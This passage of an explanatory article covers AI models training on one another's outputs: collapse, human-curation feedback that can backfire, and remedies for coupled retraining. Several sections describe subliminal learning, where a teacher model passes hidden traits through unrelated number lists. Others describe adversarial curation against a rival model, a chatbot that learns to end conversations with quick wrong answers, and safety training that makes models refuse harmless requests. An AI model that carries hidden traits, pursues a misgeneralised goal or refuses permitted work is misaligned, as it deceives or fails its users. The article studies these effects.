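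This doesn't prove that variety helped, because with more models, each one also trained on less synthetic text per round, and less training on bad data does less damage. Hodel and West agree that both effects play a part, though their further tests suggest the amount of data can't fully explain the differences. They also define diversity as the number of models, so a group of 16 counts as equally diverse even if its models become similar.

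Wang kept the amount of data fixed while changing the number of models that produced it, to separate the effects of the two. When GPT-2 trained only on synthetic text, mixing several sources lowered its perplexity by about 2 points, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. When half the text was real, mixing sources made no difference. Other models' output therefore seems a poor substitute for real data.

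### Why models drift together instead of cycling

A model that trains on another's output usually moves towards it. If model A's pictures become darker, so do model B's, and then A's darken further, which is called reinforcing coupling. If none of the responses is negative, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that the largest eigenvalue is a positive number, so any instability is a runaway. The four-model system in the table above has this kind of coupling. Ripples can still occur, for example when a disturbance travels round a ring of models and returns weaker, but they fade faster than the shared movement.

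That argument suggests how real generators might behave but doesn't prove it, because they have millions of parameters or more. A change in one feature of a model's output could push a different feature of its rival's output in the opposite direction. Opposed coupling would also arise if one company trained a filter to reject AI text and another trained a model to get past it, as with the bank and the fraudsters earlier.

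Wang's theory predicts oscillation in the number of contaminated datasets and models. It treats synthetic data like an infection that passes from models to datasets and back. Developers can clean a dataset, but it can become contaminated again, so the number of contaminated datasets may overshoot its final level and go through shrinking swings before it settles. Wang derived the infection and cleaning rates from rough public figures and calls them illustrative, so they can't show that these swings will happen.

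### Is collapse likely in practice?

The most dramatic collapses come from experiments in which each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. Developers have little reason to train models that way. Vu and colleagues found that companies that have described their training data, as with the early Llama, GPT and Phi models, reused old datasets and added new ones.

Accumulating data across rounds keeps errors bounded. Suppose each round of the sentence-length example adds one batch of the latest model's output, and the model trains on everything so far. In round t, the new batch is one of t batches, so its random error moves the estimate by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much variance. The total variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Vu and colleagues cite work with the same result for a much wider class of models.

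Accumulation doesn't keep models different from one another, however. Suppose the two models whose real data average 1 and −1 both keep those data and add an equally large batch of pooled synthetic data each round. After nine rounds, each model has one real batch and nine synthetic batches that average zero, so the models are at 0.1 and −0.1 and their diversity has fallen to 1% of its initial value. If both also collected new real data at the same rate, they would stay near 0.5 and −0.5. Diversity therefore depends on whether each developer's own supply of real data keeps pace with the shared supply of synthetic data.

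Developers can also filter the training data. One method that Wei and colleagues review uses a separate model to score generated samples and keeps only those that score well. Some outputs can be checked more strictly, for example by running a generated program to see whether it works. Such checks add information from outside the loop, as real data do. Human choices among outputs can also add outside information, though they cause complications when models share data.

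However, Wang cites a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a small share of synthetic data can trigger collapse. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. If a model's error stops growing but stays higher than it would be with real data alone, the model has collapsed by one definition but not by another.

The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, even though the web contains much more AI text, so they have not collapsed in the original sense. Synthetic data may still have hurt them, since better training methods and more computing power could hide a loss. Companies rarely publish enough about their training data to check. Meta's description of Llama 4, released in 2025, lists only publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products. Without knowing how much of the data is synthetic and where it came from, outsiders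 can't calculate the stability condition or the diversity bound for real systems.

It is harder to rule out that leading models are becoming more alike. Vu and colleagues mention a study by Wenger and Kenett that found that many language models give similar creative answers. But models that learned from the same Common Crawl pages and Wikipedia articles would resemble one another even if none had trained on another's output.

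## Can human correction of one model backfire when models train on each other?

Human correction of one model can backfire when models train on each other, at least in mathematical models and small experiments. The correction changes the model's outputs, the other model learns from them, and its response can push the first model in the opposite direction to the correction. The same kind of correction normally works on a single model.

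### One model and its users

People often correct a model by choosing its better outputs. The image generator Midjourney, for example, makes four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects these enlarged pictures, so any model that trains on it also learns from the users' choices.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own selected outputs. People see K outputs and choose each output x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much they like x. The next version of the model learns to imitate the chosen outputs.

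Suppose half of a model's pictures have warm colours and a reward of 1, and the other half have cool colours and a reward of 0. When people see one of each, they choose the warm one 73% of the time. If people choose from random pairs and the model retrains on their choices each round, 62% of its pictures are warm after one round and 93% after five.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

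(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward the first model can produce. The model therefore improves as long as people like some of its outputs better than others. But selection also uses up this variety, and in the long run only the outputs with the highest reward remain. When K is very large, t rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, with a penalty for departing from the original model that shrinks as 1/t.

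In their experiments, an image classifier stood in for the users. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was its confidence in whatever class it saw, the shares of the ten classes grew increasingly uneven, even though no class had an intended advantage. Adding two real pictures for every selected one kept the classes roughly even, and the average reward still rose. In the warm and cool example, if half the training data always come from the original mixture, the warm share settles at 61%.

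These results assume that people choose honestly and that their tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* considers platforms that disrupt a rival's model by recruiting users to choose badly on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets tastes change along with the model, in which case preferences can drift and variety can collapse. Both papers analyse one model at a time.

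### Two models with different users

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, added a second model, which can be of a different kind and has its own users and reward. In each round, both models train on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and synthetic data that people have selected. A fixed share of each model's synthetic data comes from the other model.

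The pair converges if each model's data respond weakly enough to changes in either model. For a single learner, Perdomo and colleagues needed the ratio εβ/γ to be below one. If the two models have ratios a and b, Zhang and colleagues' condition amounts to

3a + b < 1 and a + 3b < 1,

so two identical models each need a ratio below a quarter. If both always retrain at the same time, a + b < 1 is enough, and the stricter version covers every order of updating. Real data help by lowering the ratios.

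Zhang and colleagues then asked what happens to the stable point if one developer adds a little more human-selected data. Self-influence is the effect on the corrected model's score, and cross-influence is the effect on the other model's score. Both include all the feedback from the models training on each other.

### A correction that ends up reversed

Suppose a text model captions pictures and an image model makes pictures from captions, and we score each model's output for cheerfulness and detail. The captions copy both scores from the pictures. Users prefer captions that are more cheerful but much less detailed, so their choices add a correction that raises the captions' cheerfulness by 1 and lowers their detail by 3. The pictures' cheerfulness is half the captions' detail, so sparse captions lead to gloomy pictures, and the pictures' detail stays at zero. Without the correction, both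 models would stay at zero on both scores.

| Round | Captions: cheerfulness, detail | Pictures: cheerfulness, detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, −3 | −1.5, 0 |
| 3 and later | −0.5, −3 | −1.5, 0 |

For two rounds, the users get the cheerful captions they wanted. Then the gloomier pictures eventually make the captions less cheerful than if nobody had corrected them. Doubling the correction would lower the captions' cheerfulness to −1. If the image model stopped retraining, their cheerfulness would stay at 1, so the correction backfires because the models train on each other.

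This pair is stable. The total change in the captions is the correction itself, plus what comes back after one trip round the loop, after two trips, and so on. Here that is (1, −3) + (−1.5, 0) + (0, 0) = (−0.5, −3). The correction backfires because its side effect on detail comes back as a loss in the quality that users were trying to improve.

In Zhang and colleagues' own example, a correction of (1, −1) also lowers the first number by 0.5 at the stable point. But retraining would never reach that point, because one part of any gap from it is multiplied by about −1.64 on each trip round the loop, so each overshoot would be larger than the last.

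Their convergence condition limits how easily a correction can backfire. If both models respond linearly and only to each other, the condition ensures that a change shrinks to less than a sixteenth of its size on each trip round the loop. The whole correction would then have to be at least 15 times as large as its intended part to reverse the intended effect. The caption pair converges without meeting the condition, and there a side effect three times as large as the intended effect is enough to reverse it.

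### What the experiments found

The best evidence for the mechanism is a simulation of two models with 24 numbers each. The loop between them always shrinks disturbances, so the pair converges. With weak coupling (0.2 on a scale up to 1), giving one model more selected data raised both models' scores. With strong coupling (0.9), it raised the corrected model's score but lowered the other's. Before the loop took effect, the correction pointed towards a higher score for both models at every coupling strength, so the loop caused the reversal.

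Zhang and colleagues also trained two small image generators on CIFAR-10. A formula stood in for users and rewarded one model for warm colours and the other for cool ones. In each round, each model trained on 8,000 pictures, half real and half selected. To strengthen the warm model's correction, the researchers added 2,000 selected pictures a round, which raised the selected share to 60%. They compared the scores after 54 rounds, when both models had almost stopped changing.

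| Warm model's synthetic pictures that came from the cool model | Cool model's synthetic pictures that came from the warm model | Warm model's score with extra selected data |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | rises |
| 20% | 30% | rises |
| over 30% | under 40% | falls |
| 70% | 80% | stays low |

In the first row, correcting the warm model lowered the cool model's score. The third row is the only setting in which the corrected model's own score fell. More than 30% of the pictures in that correction came from a model that preferred the opposite colours, so the correction may have pushed the model in the wrong direction. The extra pictures also reduced the share of real data, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

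A comparison of two settings gives clearer evidence that the feedback loop between the models matters. In both settings, the warm model took the same share of its synthetic pictures from the cool model, but the extra selection helped the warm model more when the cool model depended more on it.

In the most strongly linked pair, the pictures' colours swung back and forth before settling near those of real photographs, a rare example of generators visibly oscillating. In other settings, many pictures became nearly uniform blocks of colour, because that is the easiest way to earn the reward. Real users would presumably stop choosing such pictures.

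The experiment with language models found no backfiring. Zhang and colleagues took two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and had one summarise long news articles and the other paraphrase short texts. Each trained only on data from the other, with no real text. Scores on their own tasks barely moved, but each model improved on the other's kind of text. Tests that cover only the intended task can therefore miss a conflict between two models' training data.

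### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader could notice captions losing detail, but models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short lists of numbers. The researchers keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format, and fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on them. The student never sees the instruction, but it often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

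How much of a teacher model's trait passes to a student depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. The students named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all of their weights, and 87% of the time when it could change them only through a very small add-on called a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Developers often use such adapters because they make fine-tuning cheaper. More distinct lists strengthened the effect, but repeating the same lists did not.

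Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. One student answered "wolf" about 50% of the time when its test began with the same standing instruction as its training, but 13% of the time without that instruction. They also found no transfer when all the weights could change. Feng and colleagues dispute their conclusion that adapters are essential, because training all the weights also passed on the trait when there was far more data.

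### Does the base model have to be the same?

Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation for why a shared starting point matters. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The student can then pick up the teacher's other traits.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by training small student models on number lists from teachers that were related to the students to different degrees. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's lists. The table shows results for Pythia models, except for the last row, which shows results for OLMo, another model family.

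| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the probability of the teacher's animal, in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

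Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

Transfer depended less on the teacher and student being related models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from text the teacher wrote. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000.

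A model trained on a rival laboratory's published text probably inherits little this way if the two models are unrelated. The risk is greater when developers fine-tune the same open model and then train on one another's outputs, or when a laboratory trains a new model on its predecessor's probabilities.

A trait could also come back after correction. Suppose a laboratory trains a bad habit out of its model, but another company's model has already learned the habit from the first model's earlier outputs. If the laboratory later trains on the other model's outputs, its own model may reacquire the habit. These researchers measured only single steps from teacher to student, so nobody yet knows how strongly a trait would return this way. The effect may often be weak, because one model can influence another much more than it is influenced in return. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, passed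 the bear preference to larger Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them.

### Do small experiments apply to large models?

The evidence that traits can pass through unrelated data extends to large models. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But most of the detailed follow-up work uses small models and harmless preferences for animals, which may be simpler to pass on than a complicated habit.

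There is much less evidence that corrections backfire. The examples involve short lists of numbers and two generators of tiny pictures, and formulas made the choices that people would make in practice. The theory also assumes convexity, a condition that real learning problems rarely meet. Zhang and colleagues treat their experiments as proof that more correction doesn't always help, not as a prediction of how often it will hurt.

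Corrections to different models could conflict. One company might reward its chatbot mainly for being helpful, while another might reward its chatbot for refusing dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues note that heavy safety training can make models refuse harmless requests too. If the first chatbot then trained on the second one's answers, it might learn those refusals even if its own users didn't want them.

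### What could a developer check?

Zhang and colleagues suggest slightly changing the amount of selected data and measuring how both models respond. Most developers can't retrain a rival's model, but they can test their own again after the rival has had time to react. In the caption example, the correction would pass a test in round 2 and fail one in round 3. Developers should also measure side effects, such as lost detail, and record how much of the selected data came from other models.

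Reading or filtering the data is not enough to catch inherited traits. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer remained.

A better check is to train two small students, one on the teacher's data and one on similar data from an unbiased model, and compare them on many traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can also shift the student's preferences for other traits. The comparison should also include the standing instruction the developer used in training, since Nief and colleagues' students often showed the trait only when that instruction was present.

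Testing the teacher can help predict what it will pass on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity could induce a trait. Traits that this method couldn't induce, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, didn't pass to students either. Tang and colleagues found that asking the teacher about its preferences predicted transfer about as well and took fewer resources. But when students learned from probabilities, teachers with equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference.

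## Which remedies work, and can the coupling be measured?

Smaller steps and staggered releases can stop the cycles that opposed coupling causes, but not the runaway that reinforcing coupling causes. An operator choosing a remedy therefore has to know how the learners respond to one another, which is hard to measure. The table shows how several remedies change the gaps from the stable point, per round and in the long run, for two of the earlier pairs. Pair A is the two share forecasters, and pair B is the boutique and the chain store that copies it.

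| What the learners do | Pair A (reinforcing) | Pair B (opposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Both refit fully at the same time | grow 10% | grow 8% |
| Both move halfway to the new fit | grow 5% | shrink 8% |
| Only learner 2 moves halfway | grow 7% | shrink 6% |
| Both refit fully, in turn | grow 13% | shrink 40% |
| Both refit with a penalty for leaving a fixed reference (weight 0.2) | shrink 8% | shrink 10% |
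| Both use one shared model | grow 10% | shrink 40% |

### Smaller steps

When both learners move only a fraction s of the way to the newly fitted model, the distance of each eigenvalue of the response matrix from 1 is multiplied by s, as it is for a lone learner's factor. Smaller steps bring pair A's eigenvalue of 1.1 closer to 1 but never below it, so the pair diverges at every s. Pair B's eigenvalues are 0.6 ± 0.9i. Smaller steps move them along straight lines toward 1, through numbers with absolute value less than 1, so pair B converges for any s below about 0.82.

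In general, small enough steps stabilise a group of learners if the real part of every eigenvalue (the part without i) is below 1. The two ride services that overshot each other's fares had an eigenvalue of −1.1, so moving 95% of the way each round is enough to stabilise them. For pair A, small steps only slow the growth of the gaps. At s = 0.1 the gaps take 70 rounds to double instead of seven, which might give someone a chance to notice.

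Pair B settles if learner 1 refits fully and only learner 2 slows down, moving less than about 0.70 of the way to a full refit each round. But slowing down can also make a pair diverge. In pair C, learner 2 holds learner 1 back, so the pair would diverge if learner 2 moved less than about 0.19 of the way each round.

Retraining less often isn't the same as taking smaller steps. If the two shops refit fully every month instead of every week, each cycle still ends about 65% larger than the last, but takes six months instead of six weeks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare "greedy" deployment, which releases a model after every small update, with "lazy" deployment, which collects more data before each release. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases and more data, but the guarantees for both methods require the same limit on the strength of the feedback.

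### Taking turns

If learner 1 releases its new model first and learner 2 then refits to data that already reflect that release, Pair B's gaps shrink by a factor of 0.6 a round, the same as each learner's response to itself. Taking turns also lets the pair settle when the links are as strong as 1.6 each, instead of 0.8. The same rule explains why the gang and the bank kept circling when they took turns. Each would stay where it was if the other stood still, so its response to itself is a factor of 1 and the gaps don't shrink.

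In pair A, turn-taking makes the error grow faster. Learner 2 now reacts to learner 1's latest overestimate instead of the previous one, so the error completes the loop sooner and the growth factor rises from 1.10 to about 1.13.

Staggered release dates don't guarantee any of this. If learner 2 refits the day after learner 1's release, nearly all of its data still reflect learner 1's old model, so the two have in effect retrained at the same time.

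### Tying each model to a fixed reference

Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest adding a penalty to each learner's loss of λ/2 times the squared distance between its model and a fixed reference model. This raises the curvature of the loss from γ to γ + λ, so every entry of the reflexivity matrix falls from a/γ to a/(γ + λ). In pair A the curvature is 1 and the eigenvalue becomes 1.1/(1 + λ), so the pair converges when λ exceeds 0.1. Real data have a similar stabilizing effect on generative models.

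The price is that the stable point moves. The table uses a reference forecast of zero for both firms.

| Penalty weight | Factor per round | Both firms' forecast at rest | Average change that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | −50, never reached | −50 |
| 0.11 | 0.99 | 500 | 555 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 5.56 | 11.11 |

A weight just above 0.1 restores convergence in theory, but the firms would need hundreds of rounds to reach an absurd forecast of 500 cents. With a weight of 1 they converge quickly, but they then forecast half the actual outcome. Only a reference of −50 would leave the stable point unchanged, and a firm that already knew that number wouldn't need to retrain.

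The reference has to stay fixed. If each firm uses its own previous model as the reference, the penalty amounts to taking smaller steps, with s = 1/(1 + λ), and pair A diverges again.

### One model for everyone, or less influence

Learners can also agree on a shared model. Li, Yau and Wai studied a network in which each learner's users respond only to that learner's model. Each round, every learner averages its model with its neighbours' and then takes a gradient step on its own data. The researchers proved that if the *average* sensitivity of the users is below the single-learner threshold γ/β, a shared stable model exists and the learners converge to it with suitable step sizes. Above that threshold, repeated retraining can diverge.

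A learner that would diverge alone can therefore converge when it is connected to others whose users react less. In a simulation with a threshold of 1, a ring of 25 learners with an average sensitivity of 0.9 converged, but a learner with a sensitivity of 1.01 diverged when cut off from the ring. When the average sensitivity was 1.01 or higher, the whole ring diverged.

This suits learners that would use the same model anyway, such as the regional servers of one email provider, which the researchers simulated with a spam filter. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that banks might want to standardise their models. But competing firms would have to show each other their models every round and give up any advantage from having a better one.

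Reducing the learners' influence on the data works against both kinds of coupling because it shrinks every eigenvalue. If both firms in pair A ignored their models in a tenth of their decisions, and the data responded a tenth less as a result, the eigenvalue would fall from 1.1 to 0.99. Any limit has to apply to the learners' total influence, since a cap of 0.4 on each fund would not help the three hedge funds from earlier.

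### Who would agree to slow down?

In pair B, slowing down benefits the learner that does it. Suppose both learners start at random distances from their stable points, equally large on average, and we sum each learner's squared errors over all later rounds. A learner's error is the distance between its deployed model and the best fit to the data that model faces. The totals below are in units of the average squared starting distance.

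| Who moves halfway | Learner 1's total | Learner 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| Only learner 2 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Both | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Each learner would rather have its rival slow down first, but it does better with half steps than full ones whatever the rival does. If firms fail to take smaller steps, the reason is therefore more likely to be misdiagnosis than a lack of incentive. A firm whose errors are growing will probably retrain more often or give recent data more weight, which makes its steps larger.

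The firms in Pair A face a dilemma. With a penalty weight of 0.5 each, both forecast 12.5 and miss by 6.25 cents. If firm 1 drops its penalty, the pair settles where firm 1 forecasts 63.6 and is exactly right, while firm 2 forecasts 40.9 and misses by 20.5 cents. Firm 2 then has a strong reason to drop its penalty too, but if it does, both forecasts diverge.

With more learners, one firm acting alone may not be able to help. Suppose six hedge funds each move the price by 0.2 per unit of forecast, for a total of 1.2. Even if one stopped retraining altogether, the other five would still total 1.0, which isn't below the threshold. Someone with authority over all of them, such as an exchange or a regulator, would have to impose the limit.

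### Why past records aren't enough

To choose among these remedies, an operator needs at least the sign and rough size of each link between learners. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that each link is counterfactual, because it describes how one learner's training would change if another had deployed a different model. Estimating a link therefore means estimating a causal effect, and a shock that affects several learners at once can be mistaken for coupling.

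A shock that affects two firms can make them look strongly coupled when they are not. Suppose both firms estimate the same average, which wanders far over the years, and neither firm influences anything. Each model is a noisy reading of that average. A statistician who predicts either firm's next model from both current models will give each a weight of about one half, because the mean of two equally noisy readings is the best guide to the average. The estimated response matrix is then close to (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5), with a spectral radius of 1, although every true entry is zero.

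### Randomised deployments

Randomising a model's actions makes them independent of outside shocks, such as changes in the market. But the link between two learners has two steps, in which firm A's model changes how people behave and firm B's model responds to that change when it is refitted. Randomising across people can measure the first step very precisely.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the prediction as one more input when learning what determines the outcome. If a lender's prediction is a smooth, fixed function of an applicant's income, the method can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of income, because the two always change together. It can succeed if the lender added some randomness to its predictions, or if the predictions fall into a few categories, since two nearly identical applicants may then get different predictions. In all cases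 the lender must have stored the predictions.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intrusive test, which temporarily replaces the model with a fixed pattern of predictions and reverses the pattern after every 1,000 cases. For example, the test might approve everyone in one income band and reject everyone in another, then swap the bands. If approvals attract more applicants of the same kind, the numbers in each band rise and fall with the swaps. Ordinary drift is unlikely to follow that schedule.

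In simulations of 100,000 cases, the method usually detected all but the weakest feedback. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without any feedback, despite a 1% significance level. It failed on a credit card dataset in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud, and it worked poorly alongside a model that had already pushed the data to a steady state, because the data were no longer changing. All the feedback was simulated, and in practice the method requires an operator to make wrong predictions on purpose, which a hospital or a lender could hardly justify. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes another intervention test, which gives a yes or no answer on whether predictions change outcomes but would not measure the size of a link to a rival.

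Randomising over people doesn't help measure the second half of the link, because firm B fits one model to everybody's reactions. The experiment has to randomise over retraining rounds instead. Suppose firm A adds a random nudge to its model each round, about as large as the random error in firm B's refits. After n rounds, the error in the estimated link is about 1/√n, so distinguishing a link of 0.5 from one of 0.3 takes about 100 rounds. A platform that releases a few dozen models a year would need about three years, and the link may well have changed by then.

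### Confidence intervals that assume stability

Statisticians have begun to work out how uncertain such estimates are. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their paper, *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, as the first on the subject. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) extend the theory to several learners in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*. They show that the distribution of the error in each learner's retrained model approaches a bell curve as the samples grow, with a spread that accumulates from all earlier rounds. If the operator assumes a formula for how the data respond to everyone's models, their method also gives confidence intervals for the formula's unknown coefficients, which determine the links between learners.

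The results for retrained models assume that the learners meet Narang and colleagues' condition for convergence, so they can't be used to test whether the learners are stable. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) gives a confidence region for the stable point of a single learner by widening the region for the current model to allow for the remaining distance. That allowance shrinks by the factor εβ/γ each round, so it stays large for a long time when the factor is close to the threshold of one, as it is likely to be for an operator worried about instability.

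### How far can a search engine move clicks?

The first half of the link has been measured in web search. Performative power is the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. The effect of any single change is a lower bound on this power, so an outsider can estimate it without knowing the whole algorithm. *Performative Power* (2022) used an existing study of search advertising to calculate that moving an advert from the second slot to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per view, about 21% of the second slot's rate.

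In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment without help from the search companies. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Adding adverts or shopping boxes as well raised the loss to 66%.

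Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use these numbers in a thought experiment about a rival price-comparison site. Under plausible assumptions about the site's search ranking and its share of traffic from Google, Google could influence about 30% of its visits. A recommender trained on those visitors would depend on Google's ranking model for a good part of its data. But nobody measured how far any such recommender moved, so the thought experiment provides only half of what an entry in the response matrix requires.

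A low score for performative power doesn't rule out strong coupling either. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, good alternatives reduce a platform's power because users who dislike a change can leave. Those who leave alter the data of whichever platform they join.

### Two recommenders in one company

A company that tests a new recommender against its old one owns both learners, so it can observe both sides of the coupling. It usually runs an A/B test, showing each version to a random group of users. Both versions keep retraining during the test, often on pooled data from all users, so each learns from what the other showed people. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error in the comparison symbiosis bias.

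The error can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the new recommender recommends more unfamiliar videos, which lowers engagement at first but yields better training data. Before any benefit from data, users score 10 with the new recommender and 11 with the old one. Training on data from the new recommender adds 3 points to either one's score, and training on data from the old one adds 1.

| Situation | New recommender | Old recommender | Apparent winner |
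|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves all users and trains on its own data | 13 | 12 | new, by 1 |
| Half the users each, pooled data | 12 | 13 | old, by 1 |
| Half the users each, separate data | 11.5 | 11.5 | neither |

In the pooled test, the old recommender benefits from the new one's exploration without taking the losses that come with exploring. Separating the data stops this, but each recommender then has only half as much data to learn from, which hurts the new one more.

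Brennan and colleagues compared three designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. One separated the data, one separated both the data and the items, and one assigned whole clusters of similar users to the same recommender. All three reduced the bias, which in the worst tests with pooled data exaggerated a recommender's success rate nearly tenfold. The cluster design reduced it least but didn't introduce a new bias from smaller datasets. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the data pooled, predicting which group each data point probably came from, and weighting the points accordingly in training.

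The field evidence comes from a large commercial recommender that boosted recently published content in some countries and not in others. People in countries without the boost also watched more new content, and the increase was larger where their viewing overlapped more with that of boosted countries. The recommender had apparently learned from the boosted countries' data what to show elsewhere. Overlap made almost no difference in the boosted countries. Brennan and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof, since countries with similar tastes may change together for other reasons.

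If the pattern is real, the influence ran mostly one way, which is enough to bias a test but not to create a cycle or runaway feedback. Companies therefore have good evidence that one learner can contaminate another's data, but much less evidence that the second learner influences the first in return.

### How to tell a coupled cycle from drift

Standard monitoring can't show whether systems are coupled. It can detect drift, which is any change over time in the data a model receives, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, notes that detecting drift doesn't establish its cause. In tests by Gower-Winter and colleagues, a detector that raises an alarm when a model's errors increase never detected self-fulfilling feedback, which can make errors rarer.

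Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, found that drifts with different causes leave different patterns in simulated data, so the records may help identify the cause. Changing something and watching the response is more reliable. The predictions for coupling in this table come from pair B.

| What to check | Cycle caused by coupling | Ordinary drift |
|---|---|---|
| Stop retraining one learner | The cycle ends and the other learner settles | The data keep changing as before |
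| Retrain both learners half as often | The cycle takes twice as many days but the same number of rounds | The timing in days stays the same |
| Halve both learners' steps | The cycle lengthens from 6.4 to about 12 rounds and fades | The data move as before, and the models follow more slowly |
| Compare the two models' peaks | One model peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the other | Both models peak together, if they retrain on the same schedule |
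| Nudge one model at random | The other model moves a round later, and the effect returns to the first model a round after that | The other model doesn't respond |

No single row is conclusive. A shock that reaches one firm's customers before the other's also produces a lag, and a learner with several parameters can cycle by itself. To rule out the second explanation, an operator would have to stop the other learners and check whether the remaining one keeps cycling. A company can do this with its own models but not with a rival's. If a company stops its own model and its data keep cycling, its model isn't needed for the cycle, although rivals' models may still be driving one another.

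A reinforcing runaway is harder to recognise because it has no cycle to time. Two models that push each other upward look just like two unconnected models following the same trend. Only stopping one of them or nudging it at random would show the difference.

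## Does continued retraining still keep AI systems on track when many retrain at once?

Continued retraining can still keep AI systems on track if they affect one another weakly or change slowly. If they affect one another strongly, every system can get perfect feedback and correct itself fully each round while the group moves further off course. This matters for AI safety because continued training after release is one proposed remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal.

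### Learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on simple requests, where solving the customer's problem and ending the conversation quickly nearly always go together. The chatbot may learn to end conversations quickly. More tests on simple requests won't reveal the fault, because both goals lead to the same behaviour on them. It appears only when customers bring harder problems and get quick, wrong answers.

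The remedy is to keep training the chatbot during deployment on an accurate signal. The hard requests then become part of its training data, and if the company scores each answer by whether it solved the problem, training pushes the chatbot towards the intended goal. The chatbot makes mistakes for a while and then adapts.

### The low-stakes argument

Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, argues that continued retraining should be enough to keep a system on track when the stakes are low. Stakes are low if no handful of decisions can do much harm, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly at first, but retraining corrects it before the total harm becomes large.

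In the formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the latency, which is how many decisions pass before the system can train on the results of an earlier one. Over T decisions, the goal is to fall short of a perfectly aligned model by no more than a constant times

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose a bad answer costs at most $10, the latency is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. The shortfall is then at most $1 million after a million decisions, or an average of $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the average is at most 10 cents. If a single bad answer could cost $10 million, the bound on the average after 100 million decisions would be $100,000.

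The proof defines the shortfall of a decision as how much worse its consequences are than those of the aligned decision, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Summed over all decisions, these shortfalls equal the total shortfall. Training on them is an ordinary online learning problem, and gradient descent has a regret bound that grows as √T if the loss is convex.

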